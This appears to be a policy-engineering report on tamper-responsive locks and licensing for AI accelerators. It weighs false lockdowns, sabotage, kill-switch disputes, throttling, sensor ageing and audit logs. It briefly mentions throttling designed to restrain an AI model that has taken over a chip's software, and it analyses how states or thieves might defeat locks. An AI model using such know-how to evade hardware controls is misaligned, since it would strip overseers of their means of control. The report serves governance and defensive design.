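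They also suggest that keeping the designers away from the finished chips would ease many worries about backdoors. This protects better against spying than against sabotage, because a spy has to get data out, while a hidden trigger could respond to a particular date or radio signal even if its designer was far away.

Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from several countries watch production and test a random sample of devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone slipped n altered devices into production and inspectors sampled a fraction p of all devices, the chance that they would pick at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 1,000, that chance is 63% for 1,000 altered devices and over 99.99% for 10,000.

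Sampling checks devices against the agreed design, so it cannot expose a flaw in the design itself, which every genuine device would share. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require designers to justify each choice to their partners. They would also test that the self-disabling mechanism triggers during tampering. Showing that it never triggers without tampering is much harder, because nobody can try every combination of signals, dates and temperatures.

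Aarne and Petrie propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that nobody could buy up a compromised batch. Random assignment would also make it hard to steer a sabotaged batch towards one country. It would not help if every chip had the flaw and the trigger could be targeted by serial number or location.

A saboteur may be able to use a hidden trigger only once. Engineers would take the locked chips apart, and suspicion would fall on whoever supplied the faulty part. If both blocs used the same design, the saboteur's own chips would also be vulnerable once the other side found the trigger.

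### Owners who stage a false alarm

An owner might set off the protections on some of its own chips and blame the sensors. The lockdown would not strictly be false, because the owner did disturb the hardware. The owner would be trying to make the rules look unworkable, or to win concessions such as less sensitive sensors, longer licences or permission to repair enclosures without an outsider present. Each concession would also make real cheating easier.

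Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips, and 0.1% of them, or ten, falsely lock down in an average year. If the owner stages five more lockdowns in such a year, the total is 15. Chance alone would produce at least 15 in about one year in 12, so the total would not look very suspicious. If the owner staged ten, the total would be 20, and chance alone would produce at least 20 in only about one year in 290.

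A few staged lockdowns are therefore easy to hide, but five extra ones would hardly discredit a whole system. An owner who staged enough to do so would stand out from others with the same hardware, unless several owners did it together. Staged lockdowns would also be easier to hide in the first years of a scheme, because nobody would yet know the normal rate.

An owner could cheaply stage a lockdown that clears after an inspection, but would have to buy new chips if the lockdown destroyed them. Making lockdowns reversible protects honest owners but also makes this kind of fraud cheaper.

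### Does a lock add much to ordinary sabotage?

Somebody who can reach a data centre's cooling, power or cables can stop it without locking its chips. For many attacks, this is a strong reason not to worry about induced lockdown. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, for example, caused a long outage that did not involve tamper sensors.

Suppose an attack would stop every chip at a site for a time u even without the lock. If the protections then lock a fraction f of the chips, and each locked chip takes an extra time r to restore, the lock adds roughly f × r to the average stoppage per chip. The lock matters when this addition is significant compared with u. For example, if 10% of the chips lock and each takes two extra weeks to restore, the lock adds an average of 1.4 days per chip.

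| Attack (assumed) | Average stoppage without the lock | Average stoppage with the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Brief power cut | 1 hour | 35 hours |
| Cooling failure | 1 day | 2.4 days |
| Severe damage to the building | 60 days | At most 61.4 days |

The lock makes almost no difference to the severe attack, and might make none if staff could restore the chips while builders repaired the site, but it makes the brief power cut about 35 times as bad. If the chips destroyed themselves instead of erasing their keys, the loss would last until replacements arrived. The sceptic's objection therefore holds for attacks that already cause long outages, but not for brief disturbances that the protections turn into lasting losses.

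The lock can also matter when someone cuts a data centre's cables. A data centre that serves customers over the internet is of little use without a connection, whether or not its chips keep running. A training run can continue offline if the data is already on site, but if the chips need licences from outside, a long enough cut stops the training run too.

The sceptic's argument is also weak when one remote action reaches many sites. Suppose an attacker wants to stop 20 data centres at once and has an independent 50% chance of success at each. The chance of stopping all 20 is about one in a million. If all 20 depend on the same authoriser, the attacker may need to succeed only once and does not have to send anyone to the sites.

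Data centres already share some weak points. Many depend on the same network companies, and a manufacturer losing its firmware-signing key would be dangerous even with today's chips. A lock would add another weak point. Operators can often switch networks or postpone a firmware update, but a compulsory licence is designed so that they cannot do without it.

Sabotage through the lock may also be easier to pass off as a malfunction. A hacker can disguise an attack on a cooling system too, but in a fleet that regularly had false tamper alarms, a deliberate lockdown would look like another one. This weakens deterrence. Aarne and Petrie assume that states can deter attacks on the system by retaliating against those they detect, but a state won't retaliate if it mistakes an attack for a sensor fault.

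A tamper alarm can put the victim under suspicion. If 50 chips in one country's data centre reported tampering, its treaty partners might conclude that it was trying to cheat. A third party who wanted the agreement to fail could trigger those alarms on purpose. Cutting the data centre's power would not normally make the country look like a cheat, so the lock makes this form of sabotage possible.

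### The kill-switch dispute

The public argument about such locks began on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies as mature, and it asked the company for explanations and proof. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the statement more bluntly, saying the chips "have been exposed" as having serious security problems, where Xinhua's English report uses "alleged". Neither version gives technical evidence. In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), an Nvidia spokesperson denied that the chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control.

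The following month, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calling built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argued that security depends on several layers of protection, so that no single flaw can shut a system down, and that a kill switch creates such a flaw. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's chips are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so misuse could affect far more than AI companies.

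Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys, and security researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. The comparison fits some proposed locks better than others. Someone who stole the signing key for Petrie's off-switch could use it to unlock chips but not to lock them. A flexHEG chip that accepts signed changes to its rules is closer to what Reber fears, because someone who stole enough keys might be able to sign a rule that stopped every chip.

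Petrie shares part of this concern and aims to prevent wrongful blocking. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and imaging sample chips in detail to find backdoors. Different batches of chips could also have different signing keys, which would limit the damage from losing one. But if one authoriser kept all the keys in the same place, a single break-in might still destroy them all. Petrie also accepts that flaws in the blocks could stop honest users, but expects the usual methods of checking chip components to control this risk. Petrie and Aarne also list freedom from control backdoors as a design goal, but concede that a compromised guarantee processor might sabotage a chip.

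Nvidia's alternative is optional software that the customer controls. This works well for an owner who wants to find stolen equipment, but a smuggler who controls a chip can leave the software off. Supporters of hardware locks could fairly reply that Nvidia's solution avoids the danger of a kill switch by giving up most of what a kill switch is for. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, though that doesn't make its security argument wrong.

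Nvidia has since moved further on tracking its chips than on disabling them. When it announced its fleet-monitoring software in December 2025, it said the service was optional and repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches. It also said that no feature allowed Nvidia "or a remote actor" to disable a GPU, according to Wccftech. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require the tool at non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Three days later, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling alone, and promised to work with the government (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

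These customers can no longer treat the software as optional, which weakens the contrast that Reber drew. Monitoring a chip is still very different from stopping it. The same caution applies to Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private view that the Chip Security Act was feasible, because that discussion was about tracking. Foster recalled the reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but Newsroom America notes that Nvidia's representatives never put it in writing.

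Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would refuse to give another country that much leverage over them. Better engineering might address Nvidia's complaint about hackers, but a government would still worry if a foreign rival held the keys. The Chinese regulator's complaint fits this view, since the regulator treated the possibility of remote shutdown as a risk in itself. Ansari also points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI agreements, works with its members' consent and cannot remotely switch off their nuclear facilities.

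Petrie leaves the question of who approves licences outside the paper's scope, but mentions domestic regulators or a group of countries as options. Ansari notes that others have proposed sharing the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions, but that nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Aarne and Petrie suggest that any one of several major states could license a chip. This partly answers the question, though a single lenient government could then keep every chip running.

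## Designing locks that are harder to trigger wrongly

A false alarm does the most harm when a device takes its strongest measure on weak evidence, as when a sensor in IBM's card trips by accident and the card permanently erases itself. Designers can make false alarms rarer or less harmful, but almost every change that does so also helps a real attacker, for example by allowing more time or leaving fewer sensors to defeat. Nobody has tried these changes on a fleet of governed accelerators, so estimates of their effects come from calculations or from other hardware.

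### Matching the response to the evidence

A graded lock keeps its harshest response for the clearest evidence of a break-in. Thales' Luna modules already do this in part, since they only log a mild temperature excursion but halt after a large one. An accelerator could have five steps:

| Response | Evidence that might justify it | Cost of a false alarm to the owner | What a real attacker gains over immediate erasure |
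|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | One reading slightly outside its limits | Staff time | A chip at full speed while staff investigate |
| Slow down | Repeated odd readings, or a late renewal | Most of the chip's speed | A slow but working chip |
| Halt | A large excursion, or a sensor that has failed | The chip's work until someone clears the alarm | Time to attack keys still on the chip |
| Erase keys | A cut mesh, or an intrusion that two kinds of sensor detect | The chip until a trusted party issues new keys | Nothing |
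| Destroy | A confirmed breach, where the chip must never run without its rules | The chip | Nothing, but the attacker also loses the circuits |

Grading helps most with heat, cold and brief voltage dips, which are common and rarely mean that anyone has opened the box. It does not help with a flat battery if the keys are in battery-backed memory.

The owner of a governed chip could not be allowed to choose which steps it takes in response to tampering. On a Thales Luna module, the owner can switch off both the controlled halt and the erasure, which leaves only a warning. Thales recommends against this even for owners who are protecting their own keys.

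A graded lock also can't wait indefinitely. In *NonSense*, a study of tamper sensors on programmable chips, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that an alarm protects nothing until the response has finished. Extreme cold or a sudden loss of voltage can disable the sensors or the erasure circuit while secrets remain in memory. The chip should therefore be designed to erase its keys before conditions reach that point. The milder steps have to fit between the limit of the normal operating range and the point where the protections stop working, and on some chips that gap may be narrow.

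### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Slowing a chip down is the step between a warning and a halt. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) designed four controls that slow an AI chip by limiting how quickly its cores get data from memory. They tested the controls on a simulated Nvidia A100 running language models. These models work in two phases: prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, when it writes the answer piece by piece. The table gives the loss of speed at the strongest setting, which cuts a resource to an eighth or makes a delay eight times as long.

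| Control | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Less space in the shared (L2) cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in reaching that cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies from that cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous reads of each core's local memory | 63% | 17% |

Each control can change level in a single clock cycle, and the prefill controls took full effect within about 80,000 cycles, a small fraction of a second. None needs more than roughly 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells. The controls generally slowed six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software, far less than they slowed the language model, though one physics simulation that depended heavily on local memory also slowed considerably. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed almost every program.

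If a chip is answering customers' questions by itself, a false trigger that slows it to 20% of its speed is much better for an honest owner than one that disables it. The benefit is smaller in a large training job, because the other chips have to wait for the slowest. One throttled chip could slow the whole job to about a fifth of its normal speed until the operator replaced it. But the operator could save the model's state first, whereas a sudden halt would lose all the work since the last checkpoint.

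Ten thousand stolen chips throttled to 20% speed do as much work as 2,000 at full speed, so throttling alone would not satisfy a regulator who wanted them to stop. A thief could also choose work that the throttle barely affects. Restricting cache space hardly slows decode, and lengthening the cache delay hardly slows prefill, so a lock would need at least one control of each kind. Training might respond like prefill, since it also consists largely of big batches of matrix multiplication, but Ma and colleagues tested only inference.

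They also want to restrain a different adversary, an AI model that has taken over the software, and they assume that nobody can alter the chip itself. Throttling is therefore a better response to doubtful evidence, such as a late renewal or a suspicious workload, than to a suspected break-in. They don't specify how the chip would detect a reason to slow down, so a bad detector could still trigger the throttle wrongly.

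Petrie and Aarne suggest a related safeguard, a basic set of permissions at reduced speed that no later update could revoke. This would limit the harm from a stolen signing key or a political deadlock. The speed is hard to choose, because setting it too high would weaken the rules and setting it too low would offer little protection. Also, no one could fix a security flaw in the basic version without the owner's cooperation.

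### Making different kinds of sensor agree

As the voting figures showed, requiring two sensors to agree before the chip erases anything works much less well if both respond to the same harmless change.

Cetin and colleagues aged a programmable chip for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above its normal voltage, then measured two common sensors at 25 °C. One was a ring oscillator, a loop of circuits whose speed depends on temperature, voltage and age. Its frequency fell by 2.6%. The other measured how far a signal travelled along a chain of circuits in a fixed time, and its reading fell by 44%. With a tamper limit set 20% below the original reading, ageing would have tripped the second sensor but not the first. Because both measure delay, heat or a drop in voltage could also shift both at once. Pairing either with a wire mesh or a light sensor would give more independent evidence.

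Even identical sensors behave differently. When the researchers heated another chip carrying 79 copies of one sensor, some ran faster and others slower, so a single limit for all of them would be too tight for some and too loose for others.

About 78% of the 44% drift came in the first 100 hours. This suggests that a manufacturer could run each chip under stress for a few days before recording its normal readings, so that most of the drift happens before the chip enters service. The result comes from one device under harsh conditions, so the right period for an accelerator might be quite different.

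The reading from the chip's built-in temperature sensor rose by 6 °C in the first 14 hours of ageing, although the chamber was at the same temperature for every measurement. From 36 hours onwards, the sensor returned a value corresponding to −273.15 °C, which is absolute zero. A tamper circuit with only a low-temperature limit would treat this as a cold attack and erase the keys. A circuit that also checked whether the reading was physically plausible could detect that the sensor was broken and halt instead. It should not ignore the sensor, because an attacker might have broken it on purpose.

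Cetin and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, along with limited correction for temperature and controlled recalibration as the chip ages. These limits matter because if the chip accepted any slow change as ageing, an attacker could move the readings gradually until a real intrusion looked normal.

If a chip erases data only when two sensors agree, an attacker needs to defeat only one of them, and the chip may also have to wait for the slower one. A reasonable compromise would let a cut mesh trigger erasure by itself, since heat does not cut wires, but require a second kind of evidence when the trigger is temperature or voltage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends that different protections both check and trigger one another, which would make them harder to attack separately. The checks would reduce false alarms, but any false alarm that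 still occurred could set off the other protections.

### Separating data keys from permission to run

A chip may hold several kinds of key, and losing some does more harm than losing others. Petrie and Aarne describe a cluster in which the guarantee processors create new session keys at the start of a job to encrypt data sent between chips. A chip could erase its session key at the slightest sign of tampering, because the operator could restart the job with a new one. Its permanent identity key is much harder to replace, because other machines use it to recognise the chip.

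A chip can control permission to run without storing a secret. Petrie's embedded off-switch stores only a public key, and a tamper alarm could cancel the chip's usage allowance until a new licence arrived.

A designer could therefore divide the response into two steps. When a sensor trips, the chip would immediately erase the session keys and any other keys that protect model weights or customers' data, and suspend its permission to run. It would erase the identity key only if it had evidence that someone had broken through the enclosure. This would protect the most valuable secrets as quickly as a conventional HSM does, but after a false alarm the owner would need a restart and a new licence instead of a new chip. This design would help with nearly every false trigger except a failed renewal, where the permission itself is missing.

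A reversible lock would leave an attacker who really had opened the box with an intact accelerator to work on, and perhaps a valid identity key. It also makes recovery keys possible, and whoever held them would become a target for bribery and theft.

For cases that need something stronger, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests deleting the calibration values that a chip's input and output connections need. The chip would stop working, but a manufacturer that kept a copy of the values could presumably restore it.

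### Spreading out renewals, updates and signatures

Longer licences protect a site from short outages but let a diverted chip run for longer, as the grace-period calculation showed. Staggering the expiry dates limits how many chips lock together. Suppose 10,000 chips have three-day licences and renew them only on expiry. If all the licences expire at the same moment, a 20-hour outage has a 28% chance of locking every chip. If the expiry dates are evenly spread, the same outage will lock about 2,800 chips. The average number of locked chips is the same in both cases, but with staggered dates a single short outage never locks the whole site.

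Staggering licence expiry dates is useful when the chips do separate jobs. It would be worse for a single training run that needs all 10,000 chips, because the run would stop as soon as the first licence expired. Licences for chips on the same job should expire together and be renewed early, while different jobs and sites should have different expiry dates. Staggering barely weakens security and spreads the authoriser's work more evenly.

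The manufacturer should stagger updates too. In the earlier example of a faulty update every 20 years, sending each update to 1% of chips first and catching the fault there would cut the average from 5,000 locked chips a year to 50. The other 99% would wait longer for security fixes, which gives attackers more time to exploit known flaws.

Isolated data centres could renew licences more often if they had a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. Petrie and Aarne point out that it could deliver licences without letting any data out. It would work with licences that the authoriser can number in advance, but not with the embedded off-switch, which has to send out a random number before each renewal.

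Several authorisers can make renewals more reliable, provided they do not all have to sign. If any k of n signers are enough, a thief has to steal k keys to forge a licence, and a saboteur has to stop n − k + 1 signers to block one. The table assumes each signer is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Time without licences | Keys a thief must steal | Signers a saboteur must stop |
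|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2.6 hours a year | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 5 minutes a year | 3 | 3 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 seconds a year | 2 | 4 |

Requiring three of five signers instead of two of three makes both theft and sabotage harder, but it also adds two organisations to run and protect. The times would be much longer if the signers shared a cloud provider or a model of HSM.

The number of signatures required could also depend on the decision. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a larger majority for a change to the whole system than for a small adjustment within agreed limits. By the same reasoning, two of five signers might be enough to extend existing permissions, while a new restriction might need four. A few hostile signers would then find it hard to lock everyone's chips, but two lenient ones could keep a rule-breaker's chips running.

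### Logs that survive a lockdown

After a lockdown, investigators need to know what the chip measured beforehand. A sealed log of those measurements can shorten the outage and help engineers prevent the next false trip, though it cannot prevent the first. Existing devices do not always make past events easy to see. The ordinary commands on a Luna module show only the last tamper event, and the operator needs a separate diagnostic tool to see any earlier ones.

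In one possible arrangement, which Petrie and Aarne compare to an aircraft's black box, the chip stores detailed logs of its workload locally, and nobody reads them unless there is an incident. The same memory could also store temperatures, voltages, mesh readings, clock corrections and failed licence requests.

To make the log hard to falsify, the chip could add to each entry a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. If the chip sent the latest hash to the authoriser with every licence request, the owner could not rewrite earlier entries without being caught. The last few minutes before a lockdown are harder to protect, because a chip that has to erase its keys within milliseconds cannot stop to sign a final report. It would need to sign its readings at short intervals while everything still seemed normal.

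Cetin and colleagues stress that a changed reading does not identify its cause. If every rack in a room warmed up together, the cooling probably failed, whereas a change in one corner of one enclosure looks more like drilling. But even with perfect logs from the chips, investigators would also need the building's records to tell whether the cooling failed by accident or because somebody hacked it.

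A signer can easily prove that it approved an update by showing the signature. Petrie and Aarne think that to prove it did not, investigators would probably need evidence from every device that holds its private key. After a renewal failure, the signers could therefore argue for a long time about who was responsible.

A guarantee processor might also mistake a permitted job for a forbidden one. The developer may not want to reveal the job to prove it was permitted, so Petrie and Aarne suggest reproducing the mistake with a harmless workload.

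Logs could expose trade secrets, and precise sensor readings would show an attacker how close an attempt had come to the alarm limit. Investigators should be able to read the logs, but the owner probably should not have the raw readings.

### Doing without automatic lockdown

The surest way to prevent false lockdowns is to remove the chip's ability to lock itself. A broken seal or an odd sensor reading would then prompt an inspection while the chip kept working. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough to verify past use. They recommend that an early research project develop a tamper-evident enclosure first, using seals, locks and cameras like those that guard nuclear material. They estimate that this would take two to ten person-years and produce results that data centres could use within one to three years.

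This approach works well against an owner who fears being caught. If inspectors examined a random 1% of chips and could always recognise tampering, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of 500 altered chips. With ten altered chips, the chance would be only 10%, but ten chips are of little use for training a leading model. Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals. Still, a company under domestic regulation would have to break many seals without anyone noticing or any employee talking.

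Inspection cannot protect secrets in the same way. A thief may need only one chip to copy a valuable model, and finding a broken seal a month later does not undo the theft, so keys that protect data still need a fast response to tampering.

Petrie and Aarne make the stronger claim that promises about future use need a response that works before the attacker succeeds. They are right about designs whose guarantee processors can be removed. Suppose a state with 100,000 chips openly leaves an agreement and expels the inspectors. Tamper evidence is then useless, because the state is no longer hiding anything. If its engineers can cut away the guarantee processors and keep using the accelerators, the promise never bound the state. Other countries could impose sanctions, but the chips would keep running in the meantime.

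It is weaker for a chip that cannot compute without a current licence. When the state leaves, the authoriser stops signing, and the chips halt when their allowances run out, without any sensor having to detect anything. With three-day licences, the state would get at most 7.2 million chip-hours, about a third of what Meta used in 54 days of training Llama 3. To continue, it would have to defeat the lock on each chip. If 50 workstations ran day and night, the time needed would depend mainly on how long each chip took:

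| Time to unlock one chip (assumed) | Time to unlock 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 weeks |
| 1 hour | 12 weeks |
| 1 day | 5.5 years |

If unlocking each chip takes a day, the other parties have years to react, and automatic destruction adds little. If it takes ten minutes, the agreement needs a tamper response. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, since Petrie's off-switch has not been built, and Petrie and Aarne say the cost of defeating even existing enclosures is hard to estimate. Because a failed attempt can trigger it, a tamper response also makes it harder for engineers to practise on the same chip until they find a method that works on all of them.

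The case for dropping automatic lockdown is therefore strong for domestic rules and for checks on past use. For a treaty that must keep working after an open breach, expiring licences could disable chips in most cases, with erasure or destruction reserved for physical break-ins. The parties would still have to accept false lockdowns from failed renewals, but sensors would cause far fewer.

### Ten minutes without cooling

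A cooling failure shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a pump stops and a rack of 72 GPUs has no coolant for ten minutes. The whole rack is in one enclosure, and the designer has set the limit on rapid temperature change too tightly, so the sudden heating triggers the tamper response. Suppose also that the manufacturer takes two weeks to restore erased keys, and that a remote inspector takes an hour to clear a halt once the cooling is back.

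| Time since the failure | Lock that erases at once | Graded lock |
|---|---|---|
| First seconds | The chips overheat and switch off. The rack erases all its keys. | The chips overheat and switch off. The rack erases its session keys but keeps its identity keys. |
| 10 minutes | Cooling returns, but the rack cannot rejoin the cluster. | Cooling returns, and the inspector starts reading the log. |
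| 70 minutes | The owner is waiting for the manufacturer. | The inspector clears the halt, and the chips request licences and restart. |
| 2 weeks | The manufacturer restores the keys. | The rack has been working for nearly two weeks. |
| Computing time lost | About 24,000 chip-hours | 84 chip-hours |

Ordinary thermal protection would have stopped both racks anyway. With the first lock, a ten-minute fault causes a two-week outage, which costs nearly 300 times as much as the outage under the graded lock. A saboteur who had hacked the pump would also gain far less from attacking the second rack than the first.

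The graded lock's sensors must keep running on battery power, so that it can still erase the identity keys if somebody cuts the mesh during the outage. The mesh must also tolerate the heat. If the heat triggered it, the graded lock would erase everything too. Garb and colleagues call it a "dilemma" that an enclosure must be sensitive to attacks yet allow for changes in its environment.

Restarting also requires a working connection. With 1,000 security blocks in each chip, the rack would need 72,000 new licences. An authoriser that could sign 23,000 a second would take about three seconds to sign them all. But if the fault that stopped the pump had also cut the network, the rack would stay locked until someone restored the connection.

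### What a buyer or regulator could require

A buyer could first ask the manufacturer for a maximum false-lockdown rate, such as one chip in 1,000 a year. The manufacturer should also supply the number of device-years behind the figure and separate totals for false lockdowns caused by sensors, batteries, clocks and renewals. The buyer also needs a limit on events that lock many chips at once, because an average can hide a rare failure of the whole fleet.

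Tests should cover temperature and voltage limits, and combinations of conditions that occur in practice, such as a cold start followed by full load. They should include aged sensors and weak batteries, since a new chip may pass easily. Testers would also need to cut the network and power together, set the clock wrong, and check that the chip recovers as the manufacturer promised. Testers should then try to break into the same chips, because a manufacturer could pass every false-alarm test by making the sensors too insensitive to detect anything.

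Public incident reports would let buyers compare the promised rate with the rate seen in practice. Each report could list the number of chips affected, the type of trigger, the length of the outage and whether investigators found tampering. Publishing the exact alarm limits would help saboteurs, so those could go only to the regulator. Owners and manufacturers may both prefer not to disclose incidents, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory.

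Existing standards partly address false triggering. FIPS 140-3 aims to ensure that abnormal temperature and voltage do not expose secrets, but a module that erased its keys in ordinary warm weather could still satisfy that requirement. IEC 61511, a safety standard for process plants, is a closer precedent. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, it requires engineers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips but does not tell them how to estimate that rate.

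The nearest equivalent for AI hardware is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which aims to protect leading AI models from the most capable state attackers. It calls for tamper protection, which may include zeroization, on the accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. It also calls for inspections of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Availability is one of the draft's security objectives, but its tamper and inspection controls set no maximum rate of false lockdowns and do not require public reports of them. The draft is designed to protect the owner, so a standard for governed chips would have to add rules on who may clear an alarm when the owner cannot be trusted to.
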